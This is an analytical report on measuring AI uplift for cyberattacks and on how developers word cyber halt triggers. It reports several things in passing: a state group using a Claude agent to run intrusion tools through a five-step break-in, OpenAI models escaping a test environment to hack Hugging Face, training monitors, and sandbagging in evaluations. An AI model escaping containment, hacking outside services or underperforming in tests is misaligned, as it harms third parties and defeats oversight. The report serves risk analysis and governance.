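Biology also has newer benchmarks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, and compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not test whether a novice could do the experiments, and benchmark scores have been a poor guide to that before. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the leading model scored 43.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, about twice as high as expert virologists, yet AI access did not help the novices in the laboratory trial finish.

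*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent but much weaker trial with human participants. Reflection, the AI company that developed Beam, compared novices planning with an early version of Beam to novices planning with Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but a comparison between two AI models cannot establish that, because both might help a great deal compared with the internet alone. Such a comparison can at most show whether Beam adds anything to a rolling baseline that already includes Kimi K3, and this trial was too small to show even that. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

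## What attack records and risk models say about real harm

Whether a model that writes exploits in a laboratory leads to more break-ins depends on who gets it, what they do with it and how quickly defenders respond. Something close to a real-world experiment on this began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Claude Mythos Preview had far outperformed earlier models in Anthropic's own exploit tests, and the company gave it to a small group of large US organisations for defensive work. Independent researchers and most other companies had to use weaker models.

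### Early access as a natural experiment

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws disclosed by 13 Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms, which could not use any of Anthropic's models. Its main source is the CVE List, a public catalogue that numbers each disclosed flaw and records the product, the date and often the finder.

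The method compares changes in the number of flaws each firm discloses, not the totals, because a company like Microsoft always discloses more flaws than a small router maker. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 flaws a month to 90 while Chinese firms' disclosures rise by half. The Glasswing firm's count has tripled, but general growth accounts for a factor of 1.5, so the estimated effect of access is the remaining factor of 2.

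| Outcome | Comparison group | Change after access |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 120% |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | Chinese firms | Up about 150% |
| Flaws that outside specialists in Glasswing firms' code reported there | Other outside researchers | Down 57% |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Chinese firms | Down about two-thirds, from 1.4% |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | 26 large non-Chinese firms | No clear change |

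The first figure corresponds to about 36 more disclosures per firm each month. It is uncertain because it covers only 13 firms, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 240%. Companies fixed the reported flaws that became public as quickly as before. But Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month and had disclosed few of them, so a backlog of undisclosed, unfixed flaws may be growing.

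The 57% fall applies to researchers who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code in 2024, relative to researchers who had not. It amounts to about one fewer flaw per specialist every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began before the launch. The specialists kept working and reported more flaws in other companies' software. Overall, outside reports to Glasswing firms tripled, from about 18 to 54 per firm each month, with most of the increase coming from newcomers.

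The newcomers also make the main result harder to interpret. Outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, yet their reports make up about 42% of the raw increase at Glasswing firms. Finds credited to the firms' own teams make up 32%, and the rest have no named finder. The newcomers may have used public AI models on the best-known products. The rise in internal finds, from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, is therefore the clearest sign of what Mythos Preview itself added.

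### Chinese and Russian firms as a comparison

Mosk also added Russian firms, which Anthropic bars as well, but this is a very weak test. Few Russian companies use the CVE system, and the nine in his sample contributed only ten flaws.

The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. The average Chinese firm disclosed 0.6 flaws a month before the launch, compared with 29 for the average Glasswing firm. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the Chinese total. Using only the 27 best-known Chinese firms lowers the estimated effect of Mythos Preview to about 90%. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can share abroad. If the authorities had tightened these rules after the launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the estimate would be too high.

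Mosk found no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese companies published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46, and independent researchers continued to report flaws in Chinese products. Public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database, but a secret change would have had to begin around the time of the launch to explain the result. The analysis also found no effect when it used a pretend launch date one year earlier, so the two groups were not already diverging.

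The 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, resemble the Glasswing members more closely than the Chinese firms do. Relative to these 26, the members' disclosures rose by only about 40%. That comparison stops in May 2026 because Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 unnamed organisations in June. The comparison with Chinese firms gives increases of about 27% and 68% in the first two months of access, so the two comparisons agree fairly well for that period. Most of the headline effect comes from later months, when nobody can check it against similar firms. Oracle's disclosures, for example, rose from 28 per month before the launch to 719 per month after June, and Anthropic has not said whether Oracle had access.

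The baseline here includes AI, because Chinese firms had weaker domestic models and Glasswing firms could already use Anthropic's public models. When Mosk added a separate term for the period after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. The 63% estimate may be slightly too low, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March and the new term absorbs part of that month's increase. It is still more informative than the headline 120% as an estimate against a rolling baseline.

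### Why the study says less about attackers

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall by two-thirds without any reduction in attacks. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 15 of them, or 1.5%. If companies then disclose 2,000 more flaws that no attacker is using, the share drops to 0.5% even though attackers still exploit 15.

This is roughly what happened. Within three months of disclosure, attackers had exploited about 6.5 of the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed each month, both before and after the launch. Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established". The count is also uncertain, since his standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%.

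Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms is also weaker for attacks than for disclosures. The first evidence that attackers have used a flaw typically appears 175 days after disclosure for Chinese products, but on the day of disclosure for Glasswing firms' products, often because someone noticed the attack first. Only eight flaws in Chinese products in the main period had known exploitation within three months, so a few late discoveries of attacks could change the result.

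More fundamentally, the attackers in this study did not have Mythos Preview. Defenders used the model to find and disclose more flaws, and the attack figures show how attackers with weaker tools responded. The study therefore cannot estimate how much more an attacker could do with the model than with existing tools. It does show that finding more flaws need not lead to more attacks within a few months if defenders get the model first. However, published exploit code for Glasswing firms' products rose by about two-thirds, which gave attackers more material to work with. Mosk also notes that attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in this period before the launch, so any reduction in zero-day attacks would take longer to appear.

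### What 832 banned accounts can show

Records of misuse give more direct evidence about attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to the attacker techniques listed in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

Most attackers used Claude for preparation. About 67% used it to develop malware and 65% to disguise code or files, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) emphasises a shift towards the later stages of attacks, but the shift is small. Privilege escalation, lateral movement, data theft and final damage together made up only 8.7% of the recorded activity, and Guru and colleagues say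 the concentration on early stages stayed stable over the year.

More alarmingly, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Each account received up to 100 points for the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential impact. Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, but leaving that grade out hardly changes the ranking. A bigger problem is that the score does not measure marginal uplift, so an expert who has Claude write malware he could have written himself may still score highly.

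Better detection could also produce this rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that each half-year has 1,000 malicious accounts, 330 of them risky (invented figures). If Anthropic catches 20% of both risky and other accounts in the first half-year, its sample contains 66 risky accounts and 134 others, so 33% are risky. If it catches 52% of risky accounts in the next half-year and still 20% of the others, the sample contains 172 risky accounts and 134 others, so the risky share rises to 56% even though the attackers have not changed.

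The sample is selective in other ways. It leaves out attackers who weren't caught by Anthropic, used another company's model, ran a model on their own computers, or used no AI. Anthropic included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, which may favour people who did a lot with Claude. If Claude refuses to help with a break-in, the attacker may use Metasploit for that part, which the records would not show. The records are good evidence that attackers use AI for a wide range of tasks, but they can't show how common such attackers are or how well they would have done without AI.

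Anthropic reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. This is weak evidence that AI helps beginners catch up, because there is no matching figure for beginners without AI, and Metasploit also lets beginners use many techniques.

### An AI operator with ordinary tools

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. It received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk attackers also used at least 30.

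Guru and colleagues describe the equipment. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, with its standard hacking tools, and connected it to open-source penetration-testing programs. Claude chose which tools to run. In one break-in, it proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It scanned the target's internet-facing services.
2. It exploited a flaw that made a public web server forward its commands into the internal network.
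3. It collected access keys and login tokens from internal systems.
4. It used them to move through the victim's cloud systems, changing its approach when it met unfamiliar ones.
5. It gathered and compressed the data, and a person directed the final download.

None of these techniques was new, and a red team could have carried out each step with the same programs. The AI did much of the work that a human operator would have done. Caldera could have automated only the parts that somebody had scripted in advance.

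Claude therefore probably saved the state team labour and time more than it gave them access to new methods. Guru and colleagues do not say how many people the group would have needed without Claude, so nobody can calculate the saving. Comparing the hours people spent per target could have detected this campaign, which a test for novel exploits alone would have missed.

### Finding the expensive steps

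Attack records appear slowly and cover only some attacks, so researchers also use models to estimate how a test score might translate into harm. Google DeepMind does this in its 2025 framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack capabilities. It identifies the steps in typical attack chains that require the most time, money or skill, then assesses whether AI reduces those requirements.

In a hypothetical $10,000 attack, choosing a target costs $500, adapting an exploit $6,000, delivering it $500 and moving through the network $3,000. An AI system that chose targets perfectly and for free would save at most 5% of the total, while one that halved the cost of adapting the exploit would save 30%.

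The approach requires a baseline, because the analyst has to know what a step costs with existing tools to calculate how much AI saves. If Metasploit already contains the exploit, the $6,000 step costs almost nothing, and an AI system that can write the same exploit saves little. The costs are hard to obtain, though, and they differ between attackers, since a state team may already employ a specialist whom a criminal would have to hire.

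DeepMind's researchers had an advantage because they could use incident data from Google's threat-intelligence staff and its security firm Mandiant. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the framework's list of attack types, which includes phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They found that the list did not describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is usually just one step. Lowering the cost of an attack also has no fixed effect on harm. If the cost falls from $10,000 to $7,000, criminals might attack more companies, or they might attack the same number and keep the savings.

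### From attackers to annual losses

Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to include those responses. They built nine models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Each uses the same basic formula:

**expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

Their published example concerns ransomware. Criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the victims' files and demand payment. The no-AI baseline enters as a value for each part of the formula:

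1. **Attackers.** Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminals and groups who rent ransomware. They assume that 200 are groups of the right size, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about 9 groups, which they round to 10.
2. **Attempts.** An estimate from working time gives 150 attempts per group each year, one from past attacks gives 350, and one from the income needed to keep a group together gives 400. They settle on 200.
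3. **Success.** Their baseline chances are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining more powerful access, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for encrypting the files. Multiplied together, these give 11%, close to the 10% or so that they use.
4. **Damage.** About 30% of successful attacks lead to a payment, and the criminals aim for an average of about $100,000. Victims also pay for recovery and lose business.

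Existing tools are part of this baseline. Murray and colleagues note that free frameworks such as Metasploit often add new exploits soon after a flaw becomes public, so they do not treat the cost of exploits as a limit on the number of attacks. Most of their data come from before attackers widely used AI, so the baseline is essentially frozen at that point, though some figures from 2024 and 2025 may include a little AI help.

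The table uses their low, most likely and high estimates for the first two inputs. The results are this report's own calculations, with a success rate of 10% except in the last row. That row adds a hypothetical AI system that raises the number of groups, the attempts and the success rate by 30% each.

| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
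| Successful attacks per year | 7.5 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ransoms paid per year | $225,000 | $6 million | $60 million |
| Extra successful attacks with AI | 9 | 239 | 2,394 |

Three increases of 30% multiply successful attacks by 2.2 in every column, whatever the baseline, but the number of additional victims ranges from 9 to 2,394. The two inputs are unlikely to lie at the same extreme, so the true range may be narrower, but the table leaves out uncertainty about the success rate and the damage.

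Some inputs are weak. In the sources that Murray and colleagues consulted, the share of ransomware cases involving data theft ranges from 30% to 96%, and they call the evidence on criminals who combine ransomware with data theft "rather unclear". Two of their three estimates of the number of attempts assume a 10% success rate, so those two can't be used to check that rate independently. At the most likely input values, a group would collect about 6 ransoms a year, half the 12 that Murray and colleagues thought it might need to stay in business, so at least one input is probably too low.

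### Adding AI to the risk models

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts to imagine a system that could solve a particular hacking task and say how each input would change. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and they assessed only the ransomware example. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth as large. Agreement on success rates is therefore not enough to show that simulated experts can replace human ones. Nobody has observed the quantities being estimated, so it is also unclear which group was more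 accurate.

Estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. AI could cause a small fall by making mistakes that slow attackers down, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. If baseline damage is usually $1 million but could reach $100 million, the average is well above $1 million. An estimator who keeps the usual value but omits the extreme one lowers the average without any real reduction in risk.

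Extreme losses are a problem for the whole approach, because a single attack like NotPetya, which did roughly $10 billion of damage, costs as much as 100,000 ransoms of $100,000. The models also leave out improvements by defenders, and they cannot handle attacks that nobody attempts today, because any increase from a baseline of zero is infinitely large in relative terms. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is more useful for finding which assumption two experts disagree about.

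### Agreement and disagreement with laboratory tests

The records support the laboratory results most clearly on finding flaws. Mozilla and others had already reported finding large numbers of flaws with Mythos Preview, and the rise in flaws found internally at Glasswing firms suggests that those successes were not isolated. GTG-1002 also used a language model to direct standard tools, much as the agents in the UK's simulated networks did, but against real organisations.

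The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps less skilled attackers more. RAND's randomized trial weakly suggested that AI helps novices most, and the small gap in techniques between skilled and unskilled banned users is consistent with this. In the nine risk models, AI sometimes helps weaker attackers more and sometimes stronger ones.

RAND's two studies also suggest that an agent can be far more dangerous than a chatbot. Yet Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk scores between attackers who used Claude through chat and those who used agent tools. This is probably because the score depends heavily on what people tried to do, whereas RAND recorded whether the attack worked. About 80% of the banned users had used Claude Code, which also left fewer chat-only users for comparison.

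The sharpest disagreement is over the number of attacks. Agents have completed simulated intrusions for a few hundred dollars or less, which suggests that attackers could make many more attempts. But in the risk models, attempts per attacker are never the largest source of added risk. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would need more servers and attract more police attention, and laboratory tests impose neither limit. They may have overestimated those limits, since they were assessing the AI of October 2025. Victims and security firms mostly record attacks that succeed or are noticed, so no reliable count of failed attempts exists to settle the question.

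## How a halt trigger can be worded against the baseline

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much harm AI adds to cyberattacks, so developers have had to write thresholds without one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares AI with the tools available on a fixed date and contains a halt trigger for cyber. One of OpenAI's models has since met the trigger's condition.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

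OpenAI tracks a category of risk most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if that type of attacker could not have caused it at that scale and cost without frontier AI, using only existing tools, such as those "available as of 2021". For example, an attack that a state could already carry out for $10 million would count as net new if AI let a small gang do it for $10,000 (invented figures).

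Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. The High threshold for biology repeats the comparison, since a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". The cyber thresholds contain no date and no list of tools. A model is High in cyber if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

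- work without a person's help to find unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them
- devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The Critical level is an absolute threshold. OpenAI had already compared AI with older tools when it decided to track cyber at all, but cyber was almost certain to pass that test. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused far less damage, roughly $10 billion, so a cyberattack that severe would be new whoever carried it out.

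AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High cyber level as vague and says the Critical level seems extremely high. It also objects that High requires automation, since AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. A model that let a beginner do an expert's work, one step at a time, could fall short of both levels.

When a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. Read literally, this wording ends the halt once OpenAI has written them down. Another passage is stricter, requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but the update was late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)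 reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress, and two weeks later OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra by the 2025 wording.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on 1 September. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, about seven months after it first treated a model as High in cyber.

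Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that became public more recently. Astra took control of the program much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

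Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a capability that older tools lacked, since building reliable exploit chains against major browsers had still required experts. It is weaker evidence that Astra met the threshold as worded, which refers to "many" critical systems. The announcement describes a few and doesn't explain how much the experts steered the model. Irregular's tests of Astra also produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, OpenAI's framework allows a judgement based on all the available evidence, and the company may have had results it did not publish.

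OpenAI's published comparisons were all between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They show progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but they do not measure how much Astra adds to a skilled person with a fuzzer. The Critical threshold does not require that measurement, so the company could reach a decision without a trial or a red team.

### The Hugging Face pause and the threshold finding

Two events slowed OpenAI's work that summer. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved, and the evidence about its capabilities came later.

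The table separates the two. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, immediately after the July incident | Hugging Face |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Hugging Face |
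| Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls, 7 August | Possible Critical capability |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, until 28 August | Both: new safety and security requirements for training |
| Still held back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September | Not broken down by cause |

The division is less clear in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which names both events and describes the two-week pause as part of a general slowdown. The September account, by contrast, ties that pause specifically to Hugging Face.

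OpenAI resumed workloads one at a time. It moved the riskier ones into environments with stronger isolation from the internet and from its other systems, giving priority to safety research. Automatic monitors now check the models' activity during training. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

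OpenAI therefore never stopped all development of Astra. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest one restarted four days before the company formally declared that Astra had met the threshold. One could argue that the halt was already over because OpenAI had set the required standards by then. Its announcements describe many individual controls, but no general Critical standard that an outsider could use to check that claim. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

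The Hugging Face pause also shows that the baseline does not matter when a company's own agents break out and attack somebody. The company created that attacker and a pause can stop it, even if a human hacker could have done the same. If the worry is instead that criminals will misuse a model, it is important to know what they could already do with Metasploit.

### Other developers' wording

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the industry group's members as of January 2026. Most are variations on two ideas: AI that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. The table takes Meta's and Amazon's thresholds from the Forum's list, and Google's and Anthropic's from the companies' own later documents.

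| Developer | Cyber threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a high-level goal | Nothing |
| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Automated compromise of a well-protected company network | Nothing |
| Meta | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software | Defenders' speed at finding and patching the same flaws |
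| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | None since its 2026 rewrite | – |

The Forum points out that nobody has defined how much help is "significant", so each developer has to decide for itself. It adds that the thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out how AI could help expert, well-funded ones. There is also little agreement on which security practices make a target well protected.

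Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts its baseline in a footnote that applies to all its misuse thresholds. Reaching the cyber threshold does not trigger a halt to training. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders, though it also wants adequate protection against theft of the weights during development. It recommends only a moderate level of security for this threshold, partly because automated defence could reduce the effects of a theft.

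In January, Anthropic's entry in the Forum's list covered models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyber. Its threshold for novel biological weapons uses an unusual frozen baseline, the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline already includes language models, a comparison against it would leave out any help attackers had gained from them by then.

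### Legal wording in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks but does not order them to stop training. Its definition of catastrophic risk contains two comparisons that could be useful in a halt trigger.

The first exclusion covers information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A model would therefore not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a published exploit. Because other AI models do not count as public sources, the exclusion doesn't grow each time a company releases one. The second covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That would probably exempt a chatbot that only started a ready-made worm. Its effect on GTG-1002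 is less clear, because that group's agent ran ordinary hacking programs but chose which to use and when.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, and both 2017 worms would have exceeded it. The lowest of the document's three cyber tiers has a rolling baseline because it includes help equivalent to publicly available resources. The highest tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical wording and has no rolling baseline.

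### When a rival has released a similar model

All three companies whose current documents appear above take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also find that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause mentions safeguards but not the halt.

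Google uses two baselines. It ignores generative AI when deciding whether a model has reached the threshold, but considers other AI models when deciding how to respond. It may therefore accept weaker safeguards if similarly capable public models have few. This division is sensible because Google still records the danger even when one company's restraint would achieve little.

Anthropic has to publish a comparison with competitors if it relies on this kind of argument while the industry's overall risk is high. Its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision if the argument plays a major role. The company commits to delaying development if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Cyber capability alone would not meet that condition, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider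 pausing in other cases.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The argument has some force when rivals would continue anyway. But if every company uses this argument, each can treat the others' releases as a reason to continue, and total risk can rise without any company being responsible for much of it.

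### Six possible designs

The designs below all use invented limits. In the second, third and fourth, the task is to steal data from a particular mid-sized company.

1. **Absolute threshold:** halt if the model can build zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help.
2. **Frozen baseline:** halt if the model raises a beginner's chance of success by at least 15 percentage points over the tools of 2021.
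3. **Rolling baseline:** halt if it raises that chance by at least 15 points over everything now available, including other AI models.
4. **Cost ratio to a red team:** halt if the model's cost per success is a tenth of a red team's or less.
5. **Parity with a named expert team:** halt if the model does as well as a specified team on defended networks.
6. **Observed harm:** halt if AI materially contributes to a single attack that causes $1 billion in damage.

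An absolute threshold is the easiest to test, because a regulator needs only the model and some targets. OpenAI reached its decision on Astra within weeks, while a trial with people can take months. The main difficulty is choosing the level. If it is too low, the trigger fires on what worms could already do in 2017. If it is too high, the model may have made many ordinary attackers more dangerous before the trigger fires. The level can also shift without anyone rewriting the rule, since software that counts as hardened in 2026 may look weak in 2030. Naming exact targets would keep the level constant, but developers could then train their models on them.

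If the baseline is frozen, small gains add up and eventually fire the trigger. But old tools get worse at attacking new software. Suppose a 2021 toolkit contains exploits for 40% of the unpatched flaws that companies had in 2021 but only 10% of those they have in 2026 (invented figures). The measured uplift from AI would grow even if AI had not improved. Google's wording avoids this by excluding generative AI from the baseline without fixing a date, so the conventional tools in it can be updated for new flaws. But conventional tools are getting harder to separate from generative AI now that language models write inputs and targets for fuzzers.

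Once attackers can download a model that exceeds the frozen limit, every later model of similar ability will exceed it too, but halting one of them would take nothing away from the attackers. A rolling baseline handles this case much better because it includes the models attackers already have. If an open model already gives beginners a 90% chance of success and a new one gives them 92%, halting the new one prevents very little.

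### Drift under a rolling baseline

The same feature lets risk build up unnoticed. Suppose beginners succeed 5% of the time with conventional tools, and each of five successive models adds 10 points. With the fifth model, beginners succeed 55% of the time. No model raises the success rate by 15 points over the one before, so the rolling trigger never fires. A trigger with a baseline frozen before the first model would fire at the second.

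Developers could exploit this by releasing an intermediate version before each large step or by waiting for a competitor to raise the baseline. Frequent releases have the same effect even when developers act in good faith.

The definition of "available" also matters. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most attackers couldn't use it. A baseline that included it would have risen before the danger did, making the next public model look less important. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not weights that people have downloaded. A careful trigger with a rolling baseline would therefore count only what the relevant attackers can use, and would set a second limit, on the total gain since a fixed date.

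### Triggers based on cost, skill and harm

The two designs that compare AI with people have precedents in the companies' thresholds for AI research. Anthropic asks whether its AI could replace all its researchers at no more than about five times the cost, and Google asks whether AI could automate any of its AI research teams at roughly comparable cost. A similar cyber trigger would detect labour savings like those GTG-1002 probably made.

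A trigger based on relative cost is unstable because prices change. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, a red team costs $100,000 per successful break-in and an agent costs $20,000. The agent is five times cheaper, so a trigger set at ten times cheaper does not fire. If the price of computing halves, the trigger fires even though the agent is no more capable. The trigger also has to compare the cost of a whole attack, because port scanners have done that single step far more cheaply than people since the 1990s.

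A trigger set at parity with a named team is easy to understand, and it tests planning and adaptation as well as technical skill. Anthropic uses a similar standard for biology, asking whether AI could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In cyber, such a trigger would probably fire too late, because a model that succeeds far less often than the best team may still do great harm if thousands of criminals use it. The standard would also change whenever the team hired someone or adopted a new AI tool.

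A trigger based on observed harm is the only design that doesn't rely on a test to predict damage, and that prediction is the weakest part of the evidence. But it fires only after victims have suffered the loss, and stopping training does not remove the model from circulation. Investigators would also have to prove that AI made a material difference. A trigger based on smaller incidents would act sooner. It has some support from the summer of 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training without anyone first agreeing on a capability score.

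### The designs applied to three systems

The table applies the six sample rules to a 2017 worm, the 2016 version of Mayhem, and GPT-6 Astra, as if the rules covered all software. "In time" means before attackers can use the capability.

| Design | 2017 worm | Mayhem, 2016 | GPT-6 Astra | Can rival states verify it? | Does it fire in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | No | No | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, if both can run the model on agreed targets | Yes, if testing starts during training |
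| Frozen baseline | No | No | Probably | Partly; they need preserved tools and human trials | Usually, but it keeps firing after a halt would help |
| Rolling baseline | No | No | Probably, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Poorly; states hide their best tools | Not if progress comes in small steps |
| Cost ratio | No | No | Probably, without active defenders | Partly; costs are easy to misstate | Often, but falling prices can set it off |
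| Named team | No | No | Unknown | Only with a neutral team | Probably not |
| Observed harm | Yes | No | No publicly known case | Damage partly, AI's role rarely | No |

The worm causes enormous damage but cannot steal data from a chosen company, so it sets off only the last trigger. Mayhem sets off none, because it had shown its abilities only in DARPA's simplified environment. These results depend on the wording. The worm would set off the absolute threshold if that threshold covered any automatic attack that causes serious losses, and Mayhem would set it off if it covered any system that finds and exploits flaws by itself. Measuring cost per damaged computer, instead of per data theft, would make the worm look extremely cheap.

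The entries for Astra combine evidence from several tests, none of which applied the sample rules directly. Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That would be a very large gain over a rolling baseline if GPT-5.6 Sol were the best alternative. A run cost $429, less than 1% of the $80,000 assumed for a small red-team job. But the range had no active defenders, and nobody has compared Astra with a red team on the same defended network.

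Verification would be difficult under every design. Even the absolute threshold requires a state to let its rival test a model that it may regard as a military asset. Testing inside the developer's own facility could keep the weights from leaving, but the inspectors could not be sure they had been shown the strongest model. A model might also do worse in a test than in normal use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for further research. A published frozen baseline at least gives both sides the same starting point, while a rolling one would require each side to reveal what its own hackers can do.

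### Leaving enough time to act

Cyber scores can change faster than most review schedules can track. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 to 76% in November, a rise that a yearly review could have missed entirely.

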